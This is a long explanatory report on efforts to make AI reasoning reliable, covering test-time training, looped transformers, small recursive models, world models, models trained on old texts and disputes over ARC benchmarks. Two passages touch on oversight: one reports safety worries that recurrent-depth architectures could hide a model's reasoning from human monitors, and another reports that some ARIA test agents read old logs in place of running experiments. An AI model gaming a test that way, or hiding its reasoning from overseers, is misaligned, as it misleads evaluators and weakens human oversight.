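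Li and colleagues, who won the top paper award from ARC Prize in 2024, compared writing a program with producing the answer grid directly. They trained two models of the same design on the same problems, one for each method, and the two models solved different puzzles. Programs worked better for exact calculation and for combining several operations, while direct answers worked better when the rule depended on judging shapes visually. Writing a program therefore helps with the part of a problem that a model can state precisely. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

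Test-time training changes the model's weights during the test. If a puzzle has three example pairs, the software can hide the second grid of one pair and have the model produce it from the other two pairs. Doing this for each pair gives three exercises with known answers, and rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours turns these into hundreds. The model trains on them before it attempts the test grid. It often also answers several altered copies of the test, and the software picks the most common answer.

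*ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that test-time training raised the number of puzzles solved by a system from Ekin Akyürek's team from 5 to 29. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by a programmer called N8python, gives a similar result for a transformer with 50 million weights. The transformer solved 9.0 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it gave one direct answer to each, and 47.75 per cent with test-time training and 128 answers to altered copies. The second test also allowed two guesses per puzzle, so the extra training accounts for only part of the rise.

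ARC Prize credits test-time training combined with altered copies for the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 competitions. AlphaProof used a related method on the hardest Olympiad problems, generating variants of each one and training on them. These systems learn something during the test, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than looking up a stored answer. But they need hundreds of practice exercises to learn a rule that a person can usually pick up from three examples.

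### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its lists of numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This design, also called recurrent depth, adds steps that each depend on the one before, without adding weights. It could help with problems like the cup game, where each extra round of merging doubles the number of swaps a network can follow.

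Whether looping helps in practice depends on the task and on how many layers the model repeats. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) in which every model ran 24 layers and trained on the same 250 billion tokens. A model that ran 12 layers twice averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for an ordinary model with 24 different layers, but it was worse at predicting text. Running 8 layers three times scored 0.9 points below the ordinary model, running 6 layers four times scored 0.5 above it, and running 4 layers six times scored 4.5 below it.

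A fair test should also give looped and ordinary models equal resources. A looped model with the same number of weights as an ordinary one does more computation, and one with the same amount of computation usually has fewer weights in which to store knowledge. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and others, closely matched the models on operations per token, total weights, and the memory needed while writing. The researchers could do this because their models contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They narrowed the looped network to offset the computation of its extra passes, then added experts to restore the lost weights. The best design ran the middle half of its layers twice. Three or four passes were worse because they required an even narrower network.

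The looped models reached the same accuracy at predicting text with 6.8 to 18.0 per cent less training computation. They also did better on separate benchmarks than their text prediction would suggest. Among types of text, they gained most on program code. This is good evidence that looping helps, though modestly.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, also settled on two passes, but they ran each layer twice in a row instead of repeating a whole block. Their looped model with 20 billion weights overtook an ordinary one with 30 billion after about 600 billion tokens of training. They matched the two models by training time, although the looped model did about 42 per cent more computation. It made up the time because it needed less memory and could process more text at once. The result matters to a company that pays for machines by the hour, but the comparison doesn't isolate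 the effect of looping.

Comparing networks at the same number of test passes can also be misleading. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) compared three networks that each trained with 24 layer applications: six layers run four times, twelve run twice, and an ordinary stack of 24 run once. When each ran its whole block 32 times at test, the six-layer network scored 0.907 on a circuit task, the twelve-layer network 0.838 and the ordinary network 0.490. But 32 passes is eight times what the six-layer network had trained with, and 32 times what the ordinary network had. When each ran eight times the number of passes it had trained with, the scores were 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

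The result most relevant to reasoning comes from an experiment by Kohli and colleagues (2026), cited by Le and colleagues, with a looped network trained on problems of up to twelve steps. With extra passes at test time, the network solved some problems that needed more steps than any in training. An ordinary network can't do this by running longer, because it has a fixed number of layers. The gain levels off on other tasks. Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, scored 58.5 per cent on a test of everyday common sense with 8 passes, 64.7 with 16 and 65.2 with 32.

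Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on one anonymous source, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, but Pachocki did not deny it when he estimated the model's depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from that estimate that Astra makes three or four passes. According to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, safety researchers worry that other companies will adopt and extend the technique until people can no longer monitor a model's reasoning by reading it.

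Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much looping contributed to Astra's scores, because no comparison with an otherwise identical model without loops seems to be public. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, compares Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, which relied on OpenAI's memory features, with GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the standard harness. Astra also did far better than Sol when both used the standard harness, but the two models may also differ in size, training data and reinforcement learning. Raschka also argues that a larger model without loops would have the same effect as looping, since it could also do more computation before writing each token.

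### Small recursive models and the ablation of HRM

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights and scored 41 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It has two modules that update a shared internal state, a slow one that Sapient describes as a planner and a fast one that works out details. After each short burst of updates, the model produces a draft grid and a score for whether to stop or put the draft through another burst. Sapient compared the modules to brain processes that run at different speeds, and the paper attracted a great deal of attention.

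*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports ARC Prize's own tests of the model. HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. When the team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged, the score fell by only about five points. HRM uses more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of that gap.

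The outer loop, in which the model revises its draft, mattered much more. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. But much of the benefit came from looping during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time still beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. So the loop seems to help largely by improving training, and less by letting the model spend longer on a hard puzzle.

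The training data also mattered. HRM trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but never on the test answers. When the team left out the 560 other puzzles in its training set, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. When it answers, the model receives one grid and a code number for the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned in training which rule goes with that code. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

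ARC Prize concluded that HRM is a form of test-time training, like an earlier system by Liao and Gu, which solves each puzzle with no previous training. In both, training stores a puzzle's rule in the network's weights.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), simplified HRM by replacing its two modules with a single two-layer network. The network updates a set of working numbers six times, then uses them to revise its draft answer once. It runs this cycle three times, which makes 42 layers of computation. TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, against 40.3 for HRM, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested versions of the model on very hard Sudokus, training them on 1,000 puzzles and testing them on 423,000.

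| Version | Layers run per cycle of training | Weights | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRM | 42 | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 42 | 10 million | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights during training | 42 | 5 million | 79.9% |
| Fewer updates | 12 | 5 million | 73.7% |
| Training corrections reach only the last update | 42 | 5 million | 56.5% |
| HRM | 24 | 27 million | 55.0% |

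The loops help, since the version with 12 layers of computation does worse. But the largest loss comes from changing how training corrects the network while keeping the number of loops the same. That change alone removes almost all of the difference between HRM and TRM.

mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, went further and dropped the loops. This independent programmer trained a small plain transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about the same as TRM. The plain model still used a code for each puzzle and altered copies of the examples. Without the code, it fell to 24 per cent. It also fell to 24 per cent when its position numbers no longer reflected the layout of the grids, and to 20 per cent when it trained on each puzzle separately.

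mvakde concludes that recursion has only one confirmed benefit, which is that it adds computation without moving more data in and out of memory. TRM's reported size also leaves out more than 100 million weights that store the puzzle codes, so the network is less tiny than it looks. The plain transformer shows that loops are not necessary for a score of 44 per cent, but not that they are useless, since it also differs from TRM in its position numbers and training method. A more careful comparison suggests that the placement of the loop matters a little. In *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (2026), repeating only the attention step instead of the whole block raised a model with 7 million weights from 47.5 to 50.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, with the same training budget.

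None of these scores show that the models reason consistently. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that HRM sometimes failed Sudokus with a single empty cell, which a solver that had the rules as a general procedure would not do. Ren and Liu attribute the errors to the model's loop. In theory, further passes should leave a right answer unchanged, but in practice they can change it. Ren and Liu also raised HRM's accuracy on hard Sudokus from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent, mostly by giving the model more chances to guess, with altered puzzles and several saved versions of the network.

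### World models and energy-based models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until he left in late 2025 to start a company, thinks text prediction is the wrong basis for reasoning. He argues that a system that writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This is the same arithmetic as for the Tower of Hanoi. It assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Reasoning models do correct some of their mistakes, and GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps would be very unlikely if *e* were large.

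LeCun proposes a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. In his version, an encoder turns a video into a list of numbers. Researchers hide part of the video, and a second network predicts the numbers for that part rather than every pixel. The system can then ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) this way on more than a million hours of video, and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the goal. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the numbers each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose prediction is closest to the numbers for the goal picture. It carries out the first action and then plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data could pick up and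 place objects, and Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent with unfamiliar objects in new places.

The clearest comparison comes from physics tests by Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025), who showed networks pairs of videos, one of which was impossible, such as one where an object vanished behind a screen. A network should make larger prediction errors on the impossible video. V-JEPA, an earlier version, identified it 98 per cent of the time on one test, while networks that predicted pixels, and language models that could view video, did little better than chance. This supports LeCun's view that what a network predicts matters. But on IntPhys 2, a harder test from the same year, most models performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

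These experiments test perception and movement, not whether a world model can follow a chain of premises to a conclusion, so they provide little evidence yet about first-principles reasoning. Language models can also build more explicit world models, as when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program and planned with it. LeCun's networks may capture regularities that are hard to write as code.

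Energy-based models, which LeCun also favours, learn to score answers. The network receives a question and a candidate answer and returns one number, the energy, which should be low when the two fit together. To answer a question, the system starts from a random candidate and changes it step by step to lower the energy. It can take more steps on harder questions and stop when the energy no longer falls.

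Alexi Gladstone and colleagues (2025) built transformers this way. As they increased data, size and computation, the models improved up to 35 per cent faster than ordinary transformers. Extra computation at test time improved their text prediction 29 per cent more than it improved that of ordinary transformers. But the models were small, and each training step takes more computation. A learned energy is also a much weaker check than Lean, because the network can give a low energy to a wrong answer, and the search will then settle on that answer without any sign of error.

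### More training or a new design

Some researchers think these changes are unnecessary because the present design will become reliable with more and better training. Their strongest evidence comes from the Olympiad. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard with Lean, but experts had translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit and without a proof assistant. Models working without a proof checker had overtaken systems that used one at finding proofs of that length. Lean became important again in 2026 for proofs too long for anyone to read, which were hard to trust as well as to find.

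mvakde takes the ARC tests as evidence on the other side. Reasoning models had done very well on ARC-AGI-1, yet their scores dropped sharply when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and models without reinforcement learning have stayed in single digits. If training had produced a general ability to infer rules, mvakde argues, a model that could do the first test should have been able to do the second. One would expect some drop, because ARC-AGI-2 combines several rules in one puzzle and people need longer for it too. But the argument fits the suspicion, mentioned earlier, that developers raised the scores partly by training on generated practice puzzles.

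Outsiders can't isolate the effect of a design change by comparing successive commercial models, because companies change the size, the data, the reinforcement learning and perhaps the architecture all at once. Controlled experiments allow firmer judgements about smaller systems. The largest gains with a fixed network came from search and from tools that can reject a bad answer, as when GPT-4o went from 5 to 43 per cent. On ARC, extra training on the test's own examples also had a very large effect, while HRM's particular architecture had a small one. Looping inside a language model is a real improvement, but a company that prefers the present design can match it by using more training computation. If a looped model needs 18 per cent less, an ordinary model can catch up with about 22 per cent more.

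Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway that reasons in vectors instead of words, costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Lower cost doesn't necessarily make a model more consistent, but it has other benefits, such as making it easier to search through many attempts with a checker.

Searching or voting can repair only some kinds of inconsistency. In Google's test with sixteen answers in a row, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every try. On those prompts, voting would still select a wrong answer, and a perfect checker would reject every answer. Only improving the model itself, through training or a change to the network, would fix them. The other half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model sometimes got right, where a sound checker with enough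 attempts could remove nearly all of the errors. Most everyday questions don't come with such a checker, so consistency on them still depends mainly on how often the model is right the first time.

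## What researchers say would count as a breakthrough

Researchers disagree about how to make an AI system dependable and how to tell whether it is. There is no official test, but five proposals come up often. The last one in the table comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

| Condition | Proposed by | What success would rule out | How a system could pass without reasoning | December 2026 |
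|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new tasks as efficiently as people | Chollet | Skill that comes only from long practice | Training beforehand on generated tasks of the same kind | Met for small games, counting actions; open elsewhere |
| Invent ideas instead of applying known ones | ARC Prize, for ARC-AGI-4 | Recall of existing solutions | Trying vast numbers of candidates until a checker accepts one | No test yet |
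| Give the right answer for the right reason | Mitchell | Shortcuts and lucky guesses | Finding the answer some other way, then writing a sound argument for it | Faulty arguments rare in one physics study; companies hide the raw chain of thought |
| Apply an algorithm reliably | Linzen | Slips, and giving up partway | Having one memorised program | Close on short problems; long puzzles untested on the newest models |
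| Rediscover a theory from text that predates it | Hassabis | Recall of the theory | Leaked later text, or hints in the prompt | No serious attempt |

Only Linzen's condition directly concerns consistency. A useful version of it would have to cover many procedures, including some the system has only just read.

Mitchell's condition is harder to apply to discoveries than to everyday questions. The physicists Shalyt, Regev and colleagues note in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that James Clerk Maxwell worked towards his theory of electromagnetism using a mechanical picture of vortices. Physicists later discarded the vortices and kept the equations. A machine that had reached the equations this way would have been right for partly wrong reasons, but it would still have made one of the great discoveries in physics. The reasons matter much more to a doctor who needs the machine's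 next answer to be right as well.

### Efficiency and invention

Whether a system meets Chollet's condition depends on how efficiency is measured. GPT-6 Astra already beats the human baseline on ARC Prize's games by number of actions. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity a human brain uses on one game costs about 0.067 cents, while Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, roughly 500,000 times as much. The comparison is crude, because the price a company charges is not its electricity bill. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

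The fourth ARC test, due in the first quarter of 2027, concerns what its organisers call the "invention gap". According to Faisal, the organisers think the 2026 results showed that AI can work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The new test will require AI systems to come up with ideas that nobody has given them.

A test of whether a system can produce new ideas will be hard to score. If the designers know the answer, the solver only has to find an idea that somebody has already had. If they don't, someone has to judge whether an idea is both new and good. Tasks with a measurable result, such as packing balls more tightly than anyone has before, need no judge, but a system can do well on them simply by trying millions of arrangements.

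In an interview excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis noted that AI systems play Go at the level of a world champion and asked whether one could invent the game. He wanted systems to come up with conjectures as well as prove them.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They list human and AI examples of each, but put only a question mark for frameworks created by AI. That was in July 2026, before the autumn's wave of mathematical results. Frameworks also take time to recognize, because other people have to build on them first. The question mark is weak evidence that AI can't create one.

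In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind distinguishes deduction from induction, which generalises from examples, and from abduction, which comes up with a new hypothesis that would explain the facts. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His example of abduction is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little data to generalise from.

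*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses Max Planck's work to make a similar argument. In 1900, classical physics predicted that a hot object radiates unlimited energy. Planck fixed this by assuming that objects emit and absorb energy only in fixed amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a constant. Classical physics did not allow that assumption. The paper argues that scientists can patch a theory to absorb a small mismatch with observation, but an unbounded one forces them to change the axioms.

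Mathematical proofs aren't evidence against this objection, since a proof in Lean leaves the axioms unchanged. The ARC-AGI-3 games are more relevant. A player who guesses a hidden rule from a few moves has produced an explanatory hypothesis, so "no mechanism" now looks too strong. But a rule about doors and keys uses familiar concepts, whereas Planck's assumption contradicted the physics he had learned. It seems to be an open question whether making an assumption like Planck's is just a harder version of guessing a game's rule.

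### Testing with old books

Hassabis's test uses an old idea, so no one has to judge new ones. In 1915, Einstein completed general relativity, which explains gravity as the curving of space and time. Hassabis would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find the theory. If it can, he said, "that would be AGI", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

Success would be very strong evidence against recall, but failure would mean much less, because the physicists of 1911 had read the same books and nearly all of them would have failed too. The training text could also already contain Einstein's main clue, because he published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907 and a first calculation of how gravity bends light in 1911. He published both in German, though, and the old text that researchers have trained models on so far is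 mostly English.

The largest of these models in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether the model can rediscover relativity, but they suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1935 helicopter patent.

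Their first experiment was more modest. They showed models of this kind a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 tries at writing each new one. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on the web. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and changed a plus to a minus to write one that shifts it back. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 tries a model could also make a one-character change by luck.

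Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because of modern introductions in old books or misdated texts. Levine and colleagues also introduced modern habits by using Claude to grade Talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. They stripped library stamps and web addresses from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, and trained the model to answer questions using replies made almost entirely of words from the old passages. To look for leaks, they measured how improbable the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The model found events after 1913 more improbable, while a modern model showed little change over time. So the text is mostly clean, but a rediscovery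 test needs cleaner text, because one stray page about the theory could reveal it.

The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues' model answered 43.3 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 per cent for a modern model with about half as many weights. Guessing would score roughly 25 per cent. A system at this level has no realistic chance of deriving general relativity, so nobody has yet run Hassabis's test in a meaningful form.

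The test may not be possible with present methods. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than the reasoning models of 2026. Unless someone learns to train good models on much less text, too little survives from 1911 and earlier for the test to work.

A smaller experiment tried the same idea with astronomy. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million weights trained on texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally wrote phrases that suggested a moving Earth but never reasoned its way to a Sun-centred system. A model this small can barely keep an explanation going for several sentences, so it was very unlikely to succeed.

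Other researchers use a modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how much a disguise matters. A model with 20 billion weights saw two rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with neutral labels, no better than guessing.

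Relativity was the exception, and the model got it right every time because the formula contains the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²), which is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. The disguise therefore failed on the discovery that people most want to test. The model also scored 83 per cent on two named control cases that the researchers had constructed, which suggests that names help by carrying meaning as well as by prompting recall.

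Inventing the physics avoids both problems. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has AI agents experiment in simulated worlds that no book describes, where they have to discover the rules. But when old logs were visible in early runs, some agents tried to read them instead of doing the experiments.

### Tests that people once called decisive

Both sides have a poor record of predicting test results. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Computers did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and mostly did not solve famous open problems until 2026.

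In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrongly expected that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. When the computer Deep Blue began to beat Kasparov by brute search, Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better alternative to Turing's conversation test. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque thought a machine would need common sense to get such questions right. By 2019 language models scored above 90 per cent. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a group including Marcus and Davis accepted that the models had beaten the test, but not that they had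 acquired common sense.

The ARC tests are the best-documented recent case. ARC Prize argued in 2024 that progress towards AGI had stalled by that June because every notable system was a language model built the same way. Around the same time, its co-founder François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). After o3 beat ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted by Willison).

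Sceptics and enthusiasts could both see this as support for their view. ARC Prize considers reasoning models a new technology comparable to the invention of language models. If so, the sceptics were right that a new idea was needed, and one was found. An enthusiast can reply that o3 was still a language model with more training. Both sides accept the same facts but disagree about what to call a new idea.

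The economist Tyler Cowen declared that o3 was AGI. When o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called the result conclusive disproof of that claim. The score was good evidence about o3 but a poor predictor of how later systems would perform. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and a year later four competition teams had passed 85 per cent.

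Chollet suspects that training on generated puzzles explains part of that rise. In an article that forum users wjfox and funkervogt reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he says he believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing".

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in spring 2026, Chollet said any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the test, told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that beating it would not mean AGI had arrived, but that until someone beat it, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI."

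Astra got a near-perfect score within six months. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the score. Constantin objects that the score depended on OpenAI's own harness, and notes that many outlets, including hers, had compared it with the previous model's score in the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score still rose about eightfold.

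### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI, because Donkers had said before anyone passed that a pass would not be enough. Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of inventing a new test whenever a model passes the old one, and the charge is fair if the sceptic adds the new condition afterwards.

A test can never produce evidence in models' favour if failures count against them but passes don't count for them. ARC Prize partly avoids this problem because it also predicted that models would need far more actions than people, and reported that the prediction was wrong. It also says that its tests exist to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people. A designer who looks for things models can't do will always find a wide gap at launch. The gap is evidence about the models available at launch, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that it may reveal little about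 models six months later.

Sceptics usually reply that the old test measured less than people thought. This was true of chess, and probably of the Winograd sentences, but the claim needs separate evidence for each test, or it could be used to dismiss any result. There is some evidence for the original ARC puzzles, since o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about a quarter of its correct answers on similar puzzles. Nobody seems to have found comparable evidence for Astra's games, so the suspicion of special training is unconfirmed for now.

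Enthusiasts also change their criteria. A day after declaring o3 to be AGI, Cowen wrote that he didn't mind if people preferred not to call it that, which makes his claim hard to disprove.

### What researchers expect

Surveys are a weak substitute for a test, but people often cite one from a March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society. In that survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

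The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities and just over half from North America. Answering was voluntary, so they are not a random sample of researchers. The wording is a bigger problem, because a person who sees reinforcement learning on written steps as a new approach and a person who sees it as scaling could expect the same future and give opposite answers. The question was also about AGI, which is much broader than reasoning, and people answered it before the Olympiad gold medals and the developments of 2026. The answers show that many academics doubted the approach at the time, but not whether they were right.

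### What a convincing test would need

The test items have to be new, and the testers have to keep both the items and any program that generates them private. Otherwise companies can train on thousands of similar items, as may have happened with ARC. The ARIA agents show that this secrecy has to extend to the computer that runs the test.

Testers should write down beforehand what result would count for each explanation. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is a good example. Its researchers registered their plans in advance and published every prompt and response, the judges' verdicts and the records of human checks. The models' answers vary from run to run, so other people won't get identical ones, but they can replay the judging.

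People and models should attempt the same items in the same format, unlike in the ConceptARC study, where models read numbers and people looked at pictures. A simple program is also a useful control. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one by Case and Danger that has no neural network and searches for short rules. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. A brief search can evidently solve those puzzles, so a language model's success on them is weak evidence of anything more than search.

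An evaluation has to use the same harness for every model or name the harness next to each score. It also has to report every failure. On one benchmark, ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports the best run, so a model that succeeds one time in three would pass a given world about 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³). On its other benchmark, ARIA gives each model 50 attempts, which shows how often the model fails as well as whether it can succeed.

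Evidence about a model's reasoning process is the hardest to get. A tester can ask for the rule as well as the answer and then run the rule on fresh cases, which would have exposed Claude's rule for the middle colour. Testers need access to the weights to alter a model's internal signals, so they can run such tests on the leading models only if the companies cooperate.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this standard than the other tests in the record, though the public still doesn't know what OpenAI trained Astra on.
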